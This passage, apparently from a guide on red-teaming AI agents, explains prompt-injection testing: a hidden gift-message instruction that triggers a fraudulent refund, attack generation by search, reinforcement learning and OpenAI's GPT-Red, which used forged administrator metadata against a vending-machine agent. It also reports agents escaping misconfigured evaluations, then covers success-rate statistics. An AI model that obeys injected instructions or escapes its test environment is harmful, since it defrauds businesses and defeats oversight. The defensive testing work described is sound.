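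Some tasks do not suit the design. If an employee tells an agent to follow the steps in a document, the privileged model cannot plan them without reading the document. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a limit of any system that separates the two models. Garby and colleagues saw a privileged model, asked to read a file and follow it precisely, write a loop that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. The attacks in the file then worked when no policies were in place.

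### Assumptions and later criticism

CaMeL is designed for honest users. This suits an office assistant working for an employee, but the shop's customers may themselves be attackers. CaMeL could protect a customer from malicious instructions in a gift message, but it would still plan a fraudulent refund that the customer requests, so the refund gateway still has to check the order and the card.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that CaMeL does not inspect the final answer, so a false instruction in a document could reach the reader through a summary. They also worry about the effort of maintaining a policy for every tool in a large organisation, and about speed. A quarantined model that takes one to two seconds per call would need 10 to 20 seconds to read ten emails one after another.

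A more technical criticism is that CaMeL can leak information without copying it. Suppose a plan sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is below £1,000. CaMeL marks the flag as secret when the plan changes it. If the balance is higher, nothing changes, the flag stays public, and the plan can send it to an outsider, who learns that the balance is at least £1,000. Garby and colleagues found this kind of leak in CaMeL and point out that its tracking has not been proved sound. An attacker who cannot write the plan would have to wait for one that happens to contain this pattern, so the leak is not easy to exploit.

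Policies that check one tool call at a time also cannot require a later step, such as the shop messaging the customer after every refund. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a diagram of all the states it could pass through and checks such rules before any tool runs. If a check fails, the privileged model receives the failing path and tries to repair the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

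Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can explicitly accept a piece of untrusted data for a particular use. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. Labels can show that the payment details came from the file, but the user asked the agent to use that file, so only a check against another record, such as the supplier's known account, would reveal the fraud.

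Testers of a system like CaMeL should plant false values as well as instructions, and confirm that each one's label reaches the tool. They should also run ordinary tasks under the same policies, because a business whose assistant refuses half its customers' requests may loosen the policies after the test.

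## Attacking the whole application

An application can fail even when each of its parts passes its own tests. Suppose the shop lets people who receive a faulty gift request a refund, which goes to the buyer's card. A man buys a £35 kettle as a gift and hides an instruction to request a refund in the gift message. When the recipient asks how long the guarantee lasts, the assistant reads the message in her order record and follows the instruction. The gateway confirms that the order is real, the amount is right, the money will go back to the original card, and the recipient may request a refund. It then refunds the buyer, and the recipient still has the kettle. Every check worked as designed, but none established whether the recipient had asked for a refund.

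To find failures like this, testers attack the running application from an outsider's position.

### Choosing a goal and an entry point

The tester starts by choosing a harm and defining it so that she can check afterwards whether it happened. Here, the attack succeeds if the payment records show a refund that the recipient never requested. Two testers would agree on whether that had happened, but they might disagree if the goal were to "compromise the assistant".

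The entry point is the gift message. Suppose the buyer can write 200 characters and can't see the assistant's reply from his own account, only whether his card is refunded. He can still read every reply by opening a second account and sending gifts to it. The tester should therefore use two accounts as well, and revise each message after reading how the last one failed.

OWASP AI Exchange has a nine-step procedure for testing prompt injection. The tester first collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, and checks that they cover the main strategies, such as overriding instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and encoding the text. She sets aside attacks that wouldn't cause harm the shop cares about and tailors the rest. For example, she rewrites a stock attack that makes a chatbot say something rude so that it requests a refund and fits in a gift message.

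She then pairs each attack with a way of detecting success. In one of the guide's examples, a support ticket contains hidden text that tells the assistant to retrieve a database password and include it in the reply. The test checks whether the assistant calls the password tool and then takes any action that sends data out. Another example asks for someone's phone number and counts any series of digits in the answer as a success. At the shop, that detector would flag every order number. A better test would put an invented phone number in a test record and search the answers for that number.

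### Isolating the test

The test system should match production closely, but its effects must not reach real people. The shop can keep the same model, prompts, tools and permissions, but use accounts with invented names and addresses and connect the refund tool to a payment service that records refunds without moving money. The assistant's keys should work only in the test system, but it is easy to accidentally copy a live key from production along with the other settings.

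The test machines should reach only a short list of addresses, such as those of the model provider, the dummy payment service and a server on which the tester plays the attacker. A firewall should enforce the list, because the assistant may ignore an instruction to stay inside the test. Domain name lookups and software downloads need limits too, since both can carry data out. If the tester uses another agent to generate attacks, the same limits should apply to it. Before the first attack, she tries to open an outside website and log in to the live refund service from inside the test system, and both attempts should fail. In 2026, AI agents in misconfigured evaluations reached the systems of real organisations.

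The team also agrees on stop conditions. It might halt the test if a real customer's name appears, if the assistant tries to contact an unlisted address, or if the number of refunds passes a limit. Software should then revoke the assistant's keys and cut its network connection, and a named person should decide whether to resume. After the test, the team deletes the planted text, including any copies in the search index.

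### Running the attacks and checking what changed

The tester orders a gift through the test shop's checkout and puts her attack in the gift message, so it passes through the same length limit and filters as any other message. She then logs in as the recipient, asks about the guarantee, and collects the records of each step.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Finished prompt | Whether the gift message reached the model, and in what form |
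| Injection detector's log | Whether the detector flagged the message |
| Tool calls | Whether the model requested a refund |
| Gateway's log | Whether the gateway allowed the request |
| Payment records | Whether money would have moved |

These records show where a failed attack stopped. If the detector blocked all 50 messages, the tester has learned nothing about how the model would have responded to them. The assistant's reply is much weaker evidence, since it may report a refund that the gateway refused.

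The tester restores the test system after every run. Otherwise, a kettle refunded in the first run could not be refunded again in the second, and she would record a working attack as a failure.

The guide recommends varying each attack with synonyms, encodings and different formatting. It gives a system little credit for resisting only some of the variations, because if one works, the failed ones mainly show that an attacker would have to make some effort, and an attacker motivated by money will do so.

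When an attack succeeds, the tester repeats it and runs a control with the same question and an ordinary birthday message. If the assistant issues a refund in the control too, the injection is not the cause. Finally, she shortens the attack until it stops working, which helps the developers see which part matters.

Her report gives the goal, the entry point, the attacker's access, the software versions, the number of attempts and successes, and the harm. Under the OWASP procedure, the test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. The tester should assume that attackers already know the attack. For an indirect injection, the likelihood then depends on whether they can get the text into the application unnoticed, which at the shop only requires buying a kettle. An alert can make the risk acceptable if staff respond in time to prevent the harm, for example by cancelling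 the refund before the shop pays it.

### Pairing users' tasks with attackers' goals

The public benchmark AgentDojo tests agents in a similar way. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. The benchmark places the attack in data that the agent reads during the task, then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 97 user tasks and 35 injection tasks.

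| | Attacker's goal not reached | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | The agent did its job despite the attack | The user may not notice the attack |
| User's task not completed | The attack or the defence disrupted the work | The user at least has a sign that something went wrong |

Testers need both results, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack, and they run the user tasks without attacks as well.

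An agent can complete the user's task and still be unsafe. In a test by He and colleagues, an agent with a defence called SecOPD completed the user's task in 92.5% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 30%. These add up to 122.5%, so it did both in at least 22.5% of cases.

The shop could pair 20 ordinary questions with 10 attacker goals, but some of the 200 pairs would be meaningless. For example, the assistant never reads an order record to answer a question about opening hours, so an attack in an order's gift message cannot work. Including such pairs would make the attacks' success rate look lower than it is.

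### How testers generate attacks

The main methods differ in the access they need, the feedback they use and what they cost.

| Method | Access | Feedback | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | An ordinary account | Whatever the tester can see | Skilled work on every attack |
| Templates | A way to place text | None | One run per attack |
| Mutation and search | Repeated runs of the same scenario | Replies or tool calls, which a judge scores | Up to hundreds of runs per scenario |
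| Gradients | The model's weights | The effect of each token on the desired output | Heavy computation for each attack |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeated runs of many scenarios | Whether each attack worked | Thousands of runs in training, then little per attack |

People are best at finding goals and routes that nobody has listed. The kettle fraud, for example, depends on how the shop handles returned gifts, which a tester could learn from the returns policy.

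A template is a prewritten attack with a blank for the attacker's goal. One template can produce hundreds of attacks in minutes, but they all use the same trick. He et al. used a set of templates called ChatInject, whose attacks imitate the markers that separate messages in a prompt.

In mutation and search, software changes an attack, tries it and keeps the most promising versions. In two of the search methods that He and colleagues used, one language model rewrites the attack and another scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. One method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), develops several versions of an attack as branches of a tree and drops those with low scores. The other, a genetic search, keeps a varied collection of attacks and alters them to produce new ones, in this case eight at a time for up to 31 generations.

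TAP can make up to 250 attempts on each test case and the genetic search up to 248, so applying both to 420 cases could take 420 × 498 = 209,160 runs for each defence. He et al. used 40 cases instead, which reduced the maximum to 19,920.

Learning from failed attempts makes better use of a limited number of runs. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared an attacker model that revised its attack after each attempt with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

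The shop has its model's weights, so it can also try gradient methods, which use the weights to calculate how to change an attack. But an agent alternates between generating text and calling tools, and the calculation cannot pass through an ordinary tool such as a database. Wallace and colleagues add that these methods often need many queries and that the resulting attacks transfer poorly to other models.

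In reinforcement learning, testers train a model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work. A common method generates a group of attacks on the same goal and gives each a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It then calculates

A = (r − μ)/σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two attacks in a group of eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the successful attacks score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Testers therefore need some scenarios that the attacker can already win.

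### Attacks that develop over a conversation

Some attacks work through a series of messages, none of which looks serious by itself. A customer who wants a refund that the policy forbids might first ask about the policy, then about how staff handle difficult cases. She might then have the assistant draft a note explaining why her case could be an exception, and finally ask it to act on the note. By then the assistant has written the argument for the refund itself. A filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing wrong.

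Long conversations are hard to search thoroughly. With three possible messages at each of ten turns, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conversations, so testers have to drop the unpromising ones early. Test software can save a conversation at, for example, the sixth turn and try several endings from there, but a customer may have to start again each time. The test report should therefore state how many messages a customer would need to send.

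OWASP AI Exchange also recommends filling the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. If the application makes room by dropping older text, the tester should check that it keeps the refund policy. The people who approve actions are another target. A tester could send staff 30 harmless refund requests before a harmful one, or mark the harmful one as urgent, and see whether they still read it carefully.

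### What testing tools automate

Several open-source tools automate the repetitive work. garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends prepared attacks to a model and runs detectors on the replies. PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft, lets testers combine goals, ways of transforming text and scoring methods, and can use one model to hold a long conversation with another. Promptfoo generates attacks from a description of the application and can run them again whenever developers change the software.

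These tools cannot detect an improper refund unless the tester connects them to the payment records and defines what counts as improper. They also need a way to place text in a gift message. If the tester sends every attack through the chat box because that is easiest to set up, a clean report will cover only attacks by the customer in the chat.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI has trained its own models to find prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. In July 2026, it announced GPT-Red, which it trained with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

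GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time:

1. The training software selects a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out. These earn no reward.
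4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing its task.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders made it look for weaknesses particular to each.

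OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the model of that name with human testers on a copy of a public prompt-injection challenge. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. Part of its success also comes from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had a single attempt, and much better when it could test its attacks first.

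OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack contained false metadata that made the message appear to come from an administrator. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the attack worked on a system that people were using, though few outsiders would have such an accurate simulation to practise on.

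In another test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well in the easy scenarios but stalled in the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over attempts in environments that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Other results for GPT-5.6 are less impressive.

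| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | About 4% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in the challenge scenarios | Under 4% |
| Hard indirect injections kept out of training | From 11% to nearly 50%, depending on the set |

The last row includes strong attacks that OpenAI had held back for testing. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tests contain wrong labels and ambiguous cases. Even so, the shop could not use the 0.05% figure to estimate its risk from indirect injections in gift messages.

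OpenAI trained both the attacker, GPT-Red, and the defender, GPT-5.6, and it designed and ran the tests. It keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests with the same attacker. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker using other techniques might do better. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the earlier challenge, but they had not revised those attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks.

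### Many successes, few techniques

Many successful attacks can come from a few techniques. He et al. studied this by running two existing tools that use reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 test cases. PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack that neither had seen in training. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a simpler training method in which the model copies actions from runs without an attack. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks, with the number of hijacked cases in brackets.

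| Model and training method | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-8B, copying safe actions | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying safe actions | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large. The others amount to one or two cases and could easily be chance. The rates are also higher than they would be on typical cases, because the researchers chose 40 cases in which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The study is good evidence that a larger collection of successful attacks need not produce a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually produces a worse one.

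He and colleagues think the tools kept rewording a few techniques. An attacker model earns the same reward for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first, so the reward does little to encourage new ones. For example, the model might repeatedly claim that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these target the wording of attacks, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their model could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a similar problem with earlier automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work.

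To measure variety in technique, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software reduced these explanations to 32 basic techniques. Another model then scored how well the known techniques explained a new attack, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If E is this score, their own tool, PIPETTE, adds a bonus of

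s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack that the known techniques explain almost completely, with E at 0.9, earns a bonus of 0.1, while one that uses an entirely new technique earns 1. A strange attack that fails earns nothing.

With this bonus, the tool found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. Training on them also gave the lowest hijack rate in all four comparisons. In the first, the rate was 20%, compared with 27.5% and 47.5% after training on the other tools' attacks. A large collection is therefore not a problem in itself. But the collections differed in size and in how the tools sampled them, so variety may not explain the whole improvement, and the researchers do not claim that it does. They also have not compared the scoring model's judgements with those of people.

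*AutoPI* (2026), another method for generating prompt injections, also measures the number of distinct techniques separately from the success rate. For a small campaign, the shop's tester can count the techniques by hand. If 200 gift messages produce refunds, she groups them by how they redirect the assistant. Perhaps 180 falsely state that the recipient has already asked for a refund, 15 imitate a message from staff and 5 forge a tool result. She would report three techniques, with the number of attempts and successes for each.

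She can then use a repair to test her grouping. Suppose the shop blocks false claims that the recipient asked for a refund. If 40 of the 180 messages still work, she has probably put more than one technique in that group, or the repair catches only some of the wordings.

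## Measuring how often attacks succeed

A tester can calculate several attack success rates from the same log, depending on what she counts as one attack. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and she has to report it with the number of attempts made in each scenario.

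### One log, four rates

Suppose she tests ten scenarios at the shop, with 20 attempts at each. In one scenario, a gift message makes the assistant issue a refund in 14 of the 20 attempts, including the first. Attacks in two other scenarios succeed once each, on the 7th and 15th attempts. All attempts in the other seven scenarios fail.

| What she counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 16 of 200 | 8% |
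| The first attempt at each scenario | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| All attempts, if she leaves a scenario after its first success | 3 of 163 | 1.8% |

The rate by attempt also depends on how many times she tries each message. If she had tried the gift message 100 times and it had worked 70 times, the total would be 72 successes in 280 attempts, or 26%, even though the assistant had not changed.

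Published figures differ in the same way. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* covers a competition in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models. More than 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but every agent failed at least once, so the failure rate by agent was 100%. Gray Swan, which organised the competition, describes a later one on indirect prompt injection in *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know*. That competition had about 272,000 attempts, and Gray Swan calculates each model's rate from all the attempts against it. Competitors can give up on a difficult target or keep trying an easy one, so per-attempt rates partly reflect their choices.

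Some success rates leave out most of the attempts. The jailbreak benchmark *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides successes by the number of harmful instructions, with one finished attack for each instruction. A search method that tries 250 wordings before settling on one would still count as a single attack.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

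1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But an average of 1% can also mean that attacks always work in 1% of scenarios and never work in the rest. In that case, repeating an attack in the same scenario makes no difference. The table adds a case between these two.

| How the 1% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
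|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One scenario in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One scenario in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These cases call for different repairs. If attacks always work in one scenario, the shop can find and fix the fault. If attacks have a small chance of working in every scenario, there is no single fault to fix, and the shop needs limits that hold whatever the model does, such as a refund gateway that checks every request. Both cases can produce the same average, so the tester needs to make several attempts at each scenario and publish the counts per scenario.

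The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate over 15 would have been about 3.0%, so the successes were probably somewhat concentrated. The Space Lab is a second-hand source and the figures are rounded, but the tenfold difference between the two rates shows that comparing one model's single-attempt rate with another's rate over 15 would be very misleading. The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% over 15 attempts.

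A test should make as many attempts as an attacker could afford. Anyone can post a hundred tips on the shop's help pages for free. Attaching a hundred gift messages to £35 kettles would cost £3,500, although an attacker would presumably look for a cheaper gift. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each reply does better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the shop closes after three suspicious messages does worse.

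### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successes still leaves room for a success rate above zero. After n independent attempts, the highest plausible rate p at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same bound as for the backdoor scanners that raised no false alarms. For large n it is close to

p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no successes, the upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a tester would see 300 failures in a row slightly less than 5% of the time.

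The 300 attempts have to be independent draws from the population the tester wants to describe. If she made 30 attempts at each of ten scenarios, her sample size for estimating the share of all scenarios in which such attacks work is 10, not 300, and the exact upper bound on that share is 26%. The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those she tested, so a new kind of attack could succeed every time.

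According to The Space Lab, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's extra safeguards were on. If those scenarios are typical of what the agent will encounter, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. Without the safeguards, the reported rate was 3.70%. No whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives 3.70%, so that rate probably counts attempts, and the difference between the two figures does not show how much the safeguards helped.

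For results with a few successes, *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defending agents by adjusting their internal activations, reports Wilson intervals. If p̂ is the observed rate in n attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 2 of 50 attempts succeed, the 95% Wilson score interval for the attack's success rate is 1.1% to 13.5%. The simpler normal approximation is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives −1.4% to 9.4%, but a success rate cannot be negative. If no attempts succeed, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test has proved the attack never works.

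Neither interval accounts for chance in the search for attacks. The search software makes random choices, so a second search can find better or worse attacks. *Divide and Inject* (2026) ran two search methods three times each on four models, with the same 81 pairs of tasks and attack goals. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points. A three-point gap between two defences, each tested with one search, may therefore come from the searches. Repeating the search also does not show how the attacks would do on new tasks, which can change the success rate much more. One of the methods succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 30% of cases in Slack, 56% in email and 85% in GitHub.

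### Who decides that an attack worked

A judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. Each kind makes its own mistakes.

| Judge | What it examines | A mistake it could make at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| State check | Payment records, tool calls or files | It misses an address that the assistant reveals in a reply, because no record changes |
| Pattern matching | Whether a particular string appears | It counts a reply that quotes the string as part of a warning |
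| Model | The conversation, compared with a description of success | It believes the assistant's claim to have issued a refund |
| Person | The same, or anything else on record | After 500 transcripts, she skims past a leaked address |

*AutoPI* notes that benchmarks for agents usually check whether an attack succeeded with a program that reads the state of the environment or the tool calls, and that some add a model to judge criteria a program cannot check. The shop can use its payment records to check whether an attack produced a refund.

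Pattern matching suits questions with one recognisable answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) tests prompt injection with a dataset that gives every injected instruction a short witness string. The attack counts as successful if the string appears anywhere in the reply. This check is repeatable and takes little computation, but it ignores the meaning of the reply. That is why word matching overstated the attacks' success in Dahal and Xiong's tests of planted documents.

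Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded usually requires reading the reply. Jiang, Li and colleagues write in *SceneJailEval* that lists of forbidden words miss many successes because harmful replies can be subtle, and that classifiers trained on toxic text work less well on text unlike their training data. They consider large language models more accurate judges. Definitions of success also vary. Chen and colleagues count a reply only if it breaks the safety policy and addresses the harmful instruction, so an offensive but irrelevant reply would not qualify. Their framework includes 19 judging methods.

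### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly records as failures. If the true success rate is r, the judge will report

observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it mistakes for successes. Solving for r gives

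r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reports an attack success rate of 6%. The corrected estimate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would have recorded 60 successes, about 31 of them real and 29 false alarms, and missed three or four real successes.

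When attacks rarely work, the estimated success rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. A recorded success rate of 6% would mean a true rate of 5.6% if the specificity were 99%, but only 1.2% if it were 95%. At 94%, the judge's mistakes could account for every recorded success. Suppose the tester checks the judge against 200 failed attacks that people have labelled and finds 6 errors. She would estimate the specificity at 97%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%, even if she knew the sensitivity exactly. She would learn more by having someone read all 60 recorded successes and a sample of the recorded failures.

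The formula also assumes that the judge's error rate is the same in every test. A defence that makes the assistant explain its refusals could break this assumption, because the explanations may quote the attack, and a judge that matches patterns could mistake those quotes for successful attacks. The defended assistant might then appear less safe than the undefended one.

Developers of judges often publish an F1 score, which can't be used in the formula because it combines the two kinds of error into one number. The score also depends on the share of attacks that succeed. The judge in the example would have an F1 of about 0.93 on a test set where half the attacks succeeded, but about 0.66 on one where 3.4% did. Jiang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.995 for their own judge on an existing public dataset and 0.917 on a more varied one that they built. They report that the best earlier judge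 scored about 6% lower on the more varied dataset. A judge that looks nearly perfect on one dataset can therefore make many more mistakes on another, so the shop should check its judge on its own transcripts.

### Whether published rates can be compared

Jiang and colleagues also report that different evaluation methods often give different success rates for the same models on the same data. Rates from different tests are even harder to compare, because the attacks differ as well.

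An automated attacker may work better against some models than others. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested a new model with an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan took 85 recorded sessions of agents at work, replayed each up to the point where an outsider could insert text, and let the new model continue. An attack counted as successful if the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report advises caution in comparing models, because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models and because a model can behave unexpectedly when it takes over another model's session. Shade may have learned attacks that work mainly on Claude, which would make other models look safer than they are.

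Benchmark developers also choose attacks for different purposes. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advertises the high success rates of its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as a strength. If a developer keeps attacks because they work, the benchmark is useful for finding faults but not for estimating how often an ordinary attack would work. PromptArmor also calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks in Gray Swan's tracker compromised that model 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. PromptArmor's claim may have been true when the company wrote it.

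The tracker makes some comparisons easier because it applies the same limit of 15 attacks to every model. Its rates for prompt injection range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a difference too large to be explained by the judge's errors. The difference between Argon's 2.3% and Carbon's 2.5% could easily be due to chance.

The same agent can have very different attack success rates. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the agents that He and colleagues had trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases chosen for their difficulty. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the tests used different attacks, cases and numbers of tries, and counted different units.

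A controlled comparison changes one variable, such as the model, and keeps the rest the same, including the task, tools, permissions and judge. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) proposes what he calls an adaptive, isolated-variable method, based on a study of 14 models. He founded ClawSecure, which secures agents, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Isolating a variable is harder with adaptive attacks, because an attacker who revises his text after each failure will send different text to each model. Instead of keeping the text the same, the tester can give the attacker the same number of attempts and the same feedback with each model. The comparison then shows how well each model resists that attacker's effort, rather than a particular set of messages.

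The limit on generated tokens also needs care, because some models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act. A low limit can cut them off before they reach either the user's goal or the attacker's. *CounterSteer* therefore sets a limit for each model, uses it for every defence in a table, and does not compare figures obtained under different limits.

### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

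*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a Cisco report, compares attacks made in one message with attacks that develop over a conversation. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, using strategies such as role play, gradual escalation and splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

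| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally resistant in the single-turn tests, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. A company choosing between them on single-turn results alone would have missed this difference.

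The figures do not show how much the extra turns contributed, because the two tests used different attacks. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the best single prompt, so a capable one should succeed at least as often as an attacker limited to one message, given the same goals. Yet all three Amazon Nova models had much lower multi-turn rates. The most likely explanation is that the multi-turn test used attacks or goals less suited to those models. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal. The two rows for Grok are better evidence of cause because only the reasoning setting changed between them. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn rate.

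The multi-turn rates measure the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. If Claude Opus 4.5's conversations were of average length, its 11.2% rate could mean that attackers succeeded in as few as 11% of conversations, if every attack in those conversations worked, or as many as 54%, if no conversation had more than one success. The shop would care more about the share of conversations in which an attack succeeded, since even one wrongful refund would cause a loss.

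Cisco's formula treats every attack as independent, so the confidence intervals are also too narrow if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. In the breakdown by subject, most models faced only five attacks in each category. Even if all five fail, the true success rate could be as high as 45%. Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat results from these small groups as precise.

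They recommend reviewing a new version of a model before release if the success rate of any of the most effective types of attack rises by more than three percentage points. They chose this threshold because the largest margin of error for a model's overall single-turn rate was 2.1 points. But that margin is based on 2,006 prompts, and a single type of attack has far fewer. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 37.5%, the margin would be about 9.5 points, so many of the increases that trigger a review could be due to chance.

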